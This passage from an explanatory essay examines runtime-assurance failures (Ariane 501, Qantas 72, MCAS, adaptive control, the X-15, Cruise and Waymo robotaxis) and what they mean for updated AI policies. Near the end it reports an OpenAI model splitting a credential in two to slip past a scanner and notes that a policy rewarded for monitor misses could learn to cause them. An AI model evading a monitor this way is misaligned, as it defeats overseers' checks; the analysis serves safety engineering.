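A backup unit with the same hardware and software ran in parallel, and it had failed for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond cycle. Duplication protects against random hardware faults, which occur independently in each unit, but a design error that the trajectory triggers in one unit will also make an identical unit fail.

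A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations, but dropped the plan in 1992. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this decision, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

### Wrong sensor data

A protection system that acts on false measurements can endanger an aircraft that was flying safely. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

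The computers use the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, to help prevent a stall. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in *In-flight upset* (2011) that one of the three units supplying this angle had begun to send brief false values, or spikes. The ATSB concluded that the unit probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another.

The designers had planned for a faulty unit. The computers compared all three angles. If one of the two they normally used differed too much from the others, they used a stored value instead for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get past this check. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw.

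In Simplex terms, premise 3 failed. A decision module can keep a system inside its envelope only if it has correct information about the system's state. But the failure was very rare. ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, which puts the rate below about one in 4 million hours with 99 percent confidence. ATSB concluded that the flawed design still met the certification limit for an event of such severity.

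The Boeing 737 MAX had much weaker protection against false readings. Its MCAS software automatically lowered the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high, but it took that angle from a single sensor. A computer can detect a disagreement between two sensors, and with three it can usually identify the wrong one.

On 29 October 2018, a false reading caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* says that a similar malfunction caused a crash in Ethiopia five months later that killed 157 people and led to the grounding of every 737 MAX.

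Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists the reliance on one sensor among the nine contributing factors in Indonesia's final report. Another factor was the fallback, in this case the pilots. Boeing had assumed that they would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, and had rated the hazard "Major", two levels below the most serious category. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations, and that the Lion Air crew took longer than three seconds to respond. The pilots could not recover from every state that MCAS could create, so premise 2 failed along with premise 3.

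### A wrong model of the controlled system

An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters while it runs so that the system it controls behaves like a chosen reference model. By 1980, researchers had proved that several such designs were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that the same algorithms were likely to become unstable on real equipment.

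The proofs assumed, in effect, that the controlled system's response never lags its input by more than a quarter of a cycle. Real systems lag more than that at high frequencies, because they have fast vibrations and delays that the designer's model leaves out. Once the lag reaches half a cycle, a correction meant to cancel an error reinforces it.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple system with two fast modes that the controller's model omitted. The system's output lagged its input by half a cycle at a frequency of 16.1 radians per second. The system became unstable when they added a strong wave at that frequency to the command signal, but not when they added a slightly stronger wave at 8 radians per second.

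Small disturbances in the measured output caused a slower failure, and did so at every frequency tried. The controller changes each parameter at a rate proportional to

error × signal,

where the signal is the measurement that the parameter multiplies. A disturbance can put the same wave into both. If the two waves are in step and have heights a and c, their product averages ½ac instead of zero, so the parameter never stops growing. With a and c both equal to 0.1 and an adaptation rate of 1, it grows by 0.005 per second, or 5 in 1,000 seconds. Halving the disturbance halves both waves, which makes the drift four times slower but does not end it.

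In one of these simulations, the output appeared to settle while a parameter kept drifting, until the whole system became unstable. An engineer who watched only the output would have had little warning. The proofs contained no mathematical error, but premise 4 was false from the start because no physical system meets the condition they assumed.

A bound on the parameters can stop this drift. For the system that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, a fixed feedback parameter k gives a stable system when

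0 < 229 − 458k < 31 × 259,

or when k is between about −17.0 and 0.5. Their controller started at −0.65, so a rule that kept k between −10 and 0 would have prevented it from drifting to the edge. This is the same operation as clipping a network's weights to a box. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics, although only for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

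The bound does not prevent the other kind of instability. In the simulation at 16.1 radians per second, the system failed while its parameters were still well inside the range where the linearised system was stable. The adaptation is part of the feedback loop, so a proof that every fixed setting is safe does not cover a controller that keeps changing its settings.

NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 rocket planes, and the one with an adaptive controller, the MH-96, had a fatal accident. The controller had no stability proof. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 kept increasing its gain, the strength of its corrections, until it detected signs of oscillation, and then lowered the gain. It therefore operated close to the edge of stability by design. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with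 fixed gains.

On its 65th flight, in November 1967, the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc one minute after launch and disturbed the electrical system. Managers had not required environmental testing of the probe because it did not count as flight-critical. About three minutes later the aircraft entered a spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and within seven seconds the MH-96 was driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

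Premise 1 was already doubtful, because the MH-96 was known to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum. The untested probe then violated premise 4. The switch to a fallback was also incomplete, because Adams had changed to manual control without disengaging the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations.

Researchers disagree about how much to blame the controller for the accident. Dydek and colleagues simulated an 80 percent loss of control effectiveness on one side of the aircraft and found that the MH-96 could not recover. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the electrical fault, the pilot's displays and the warnings that ground control missed, and think that aborting the mission early would very likely have saved the flight. In 2014, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65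 Accident*, called the accident the first and only fatal loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof, and it recovered from the same simulated failure. They claim that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, which goes well beyond their evidence. The proof covers a loss of control effectiveness, the failure they chose to simulate, but not misleading displays or a pilot who misreads them.

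### A fallback unsuited to the situation

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The car's fallback was to pull over. The industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term requires only a stable stop, not minimal risk. The software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which leaving the traffic lane might have been sensible, but one of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The car stopped when it did only because it detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

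An engineering review commissioned by Cruise identified no hardware or software failure. The fallback worked as designed, but in a state where it was dangerous, so premise 2 failed. In a recall of 950 vehicles recorded by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise acknowledged that a car might pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was.

Two years later, the problem was robotaxis that stayed still. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so fast that a backlog formed. Waymo told the state regulator in a filing that the cars wait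 until someone answers, and that 829 of them operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker.

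The stationary cars added to the congestion and sometimes got in the way of emergency services. Waymo told the regulator that this happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department says dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer.

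Waymo says that asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. Waiting is a reasonable fallback for one car at one junction, but premise 2 failed for the fleet because hundreds of cars needed the same few people at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

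### Which failures carry over to updated policies

The Ariane failure is the most relevant to fine-tuning, because an update can itself create new conditions of use. Suppose an update keeps a drone's weights inside their certified bounds but changes its heading by one degree. After a kilometre, the drone is 17 metres from its old route. If engineers checked the fallback only along that route, the drone may now be over a road or beside a building, where an emergency landing is unsafe. Checking the weights against even perfectly tight bounds would not reveal this danger, because it depends on where the drone goes, and small changes in each action can add up to a large change in position.

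A decision module can prevent this if its recoverable set includes explicit limits on position and speed. The danger comes from limits that nobody wrote down because the old policy never approached them, as with horizontal velocity on Ariane 4.

An updated model and its predecessor had much of the same training, so they can share a fault, as the two Ariane units did. If they do, falling back to the predecessor won't remove it. This matters less if the fallback is a fixed refusal or a simple braking rule, because neither shares anything with the model.

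Sensor failures can happen with or without an update, but training can make them worse. The faulty unit on the Qantas flight produced spikes that defeated the check by chance, about once in 28 million hours. A policy that earns more reward when a monitor misses something may learn to cause such misses regularly. The OpenAI model that disguised a credential in two pieces to get it past a scanner shows that a model's own behavior can exploit a monitor's blind spots.

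The instability that Rohrs and colleagues found applies mainly to policies that keep learning while they control something. If a developer trains a policy offline and freezes it before release, its parameters cannot drift in use. A robot that learns while it operates has the same kind of feedback loop as an adaptive controller, and it could become unstable while its weights are changing even if each fixed set of weights had been certified.

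Long service records are harder to apply to fine-tuned AI policies. The 28 million flight hours are evidence about one unchanged algorithm in aircraft that fly in similar ways. A developer who updates a model every month never builds up such a record for any version, and can use the records of earlier versions only by also arguing that the new one behaves like them.

### The reply from runtime-assurance engineers

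Engineers who build protection systems acknowledge these failures and have remedies for most of them. The first is to compare independent sensors, which would have addressed the main technical weakness of MCAS. The Qantas flight shows that the comparison also needs checking, since the failure happened even though two of the three units were working normally throughout.

Another remedy is a dissimilar backup, written by different people using a different design. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that backup arrangements for critical software must allow for software failures as well as broken hardware. A separately written unit might have kept working throughout the flight. But two teams working from the same specification can share its omissions, and nothing in the Ariane specification would have led either team to prepare for the new trajectory. Rohrs and colleagues similarly recommended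 using adaptive controllers only where a known stable backup or some other safety net could guarantee stable control.

Engineers can also monitor the assumptions behind a safety argument while the system runs. In a commentary published with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström suggested switching off adaptation whenever the incoming signals contain too little information to learn from. He summarised the principle as "don't fit a model to bad data". A robotaxi operator could stop sending cars into an area when the number of unanswered requests passes a limit. Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

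Monitoring works only for assumptions that somebody has identified. The Inquiry Board therefore wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, which would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Such a statement is practical for a navigation unit with a few dozen variables, but much harder to write for a policy that takes in camera images or text.

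Remedies can also weaken a protection. After the power cut, Waymo arranged to send instructions to the whole fleet during regional outages, so that cars at dark signals need not contact remote staff (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This removes both the queue and a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. The change updates the decision module and needs its own evidence that cars cross those junctions safely without help.

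Most broadly, the engineers argue that accidents give a one-sided picture, because investigators study the flights on which a protection did harm and seldom count those on which it prevented a crash. One harmful intervention of this kind in 28 million flight hours is a very good record, although the figure does not include the accidents avoided. Rescues such as the one by Auto GCAS in 2016 show the benefit more directly. After the Qantas accident, Airbus kept the protection and redesigned the algorithm that processed the angle of attack. Removing the protection would have exposed every later flight to the danger of a stall to prevent a failure that had happened once.
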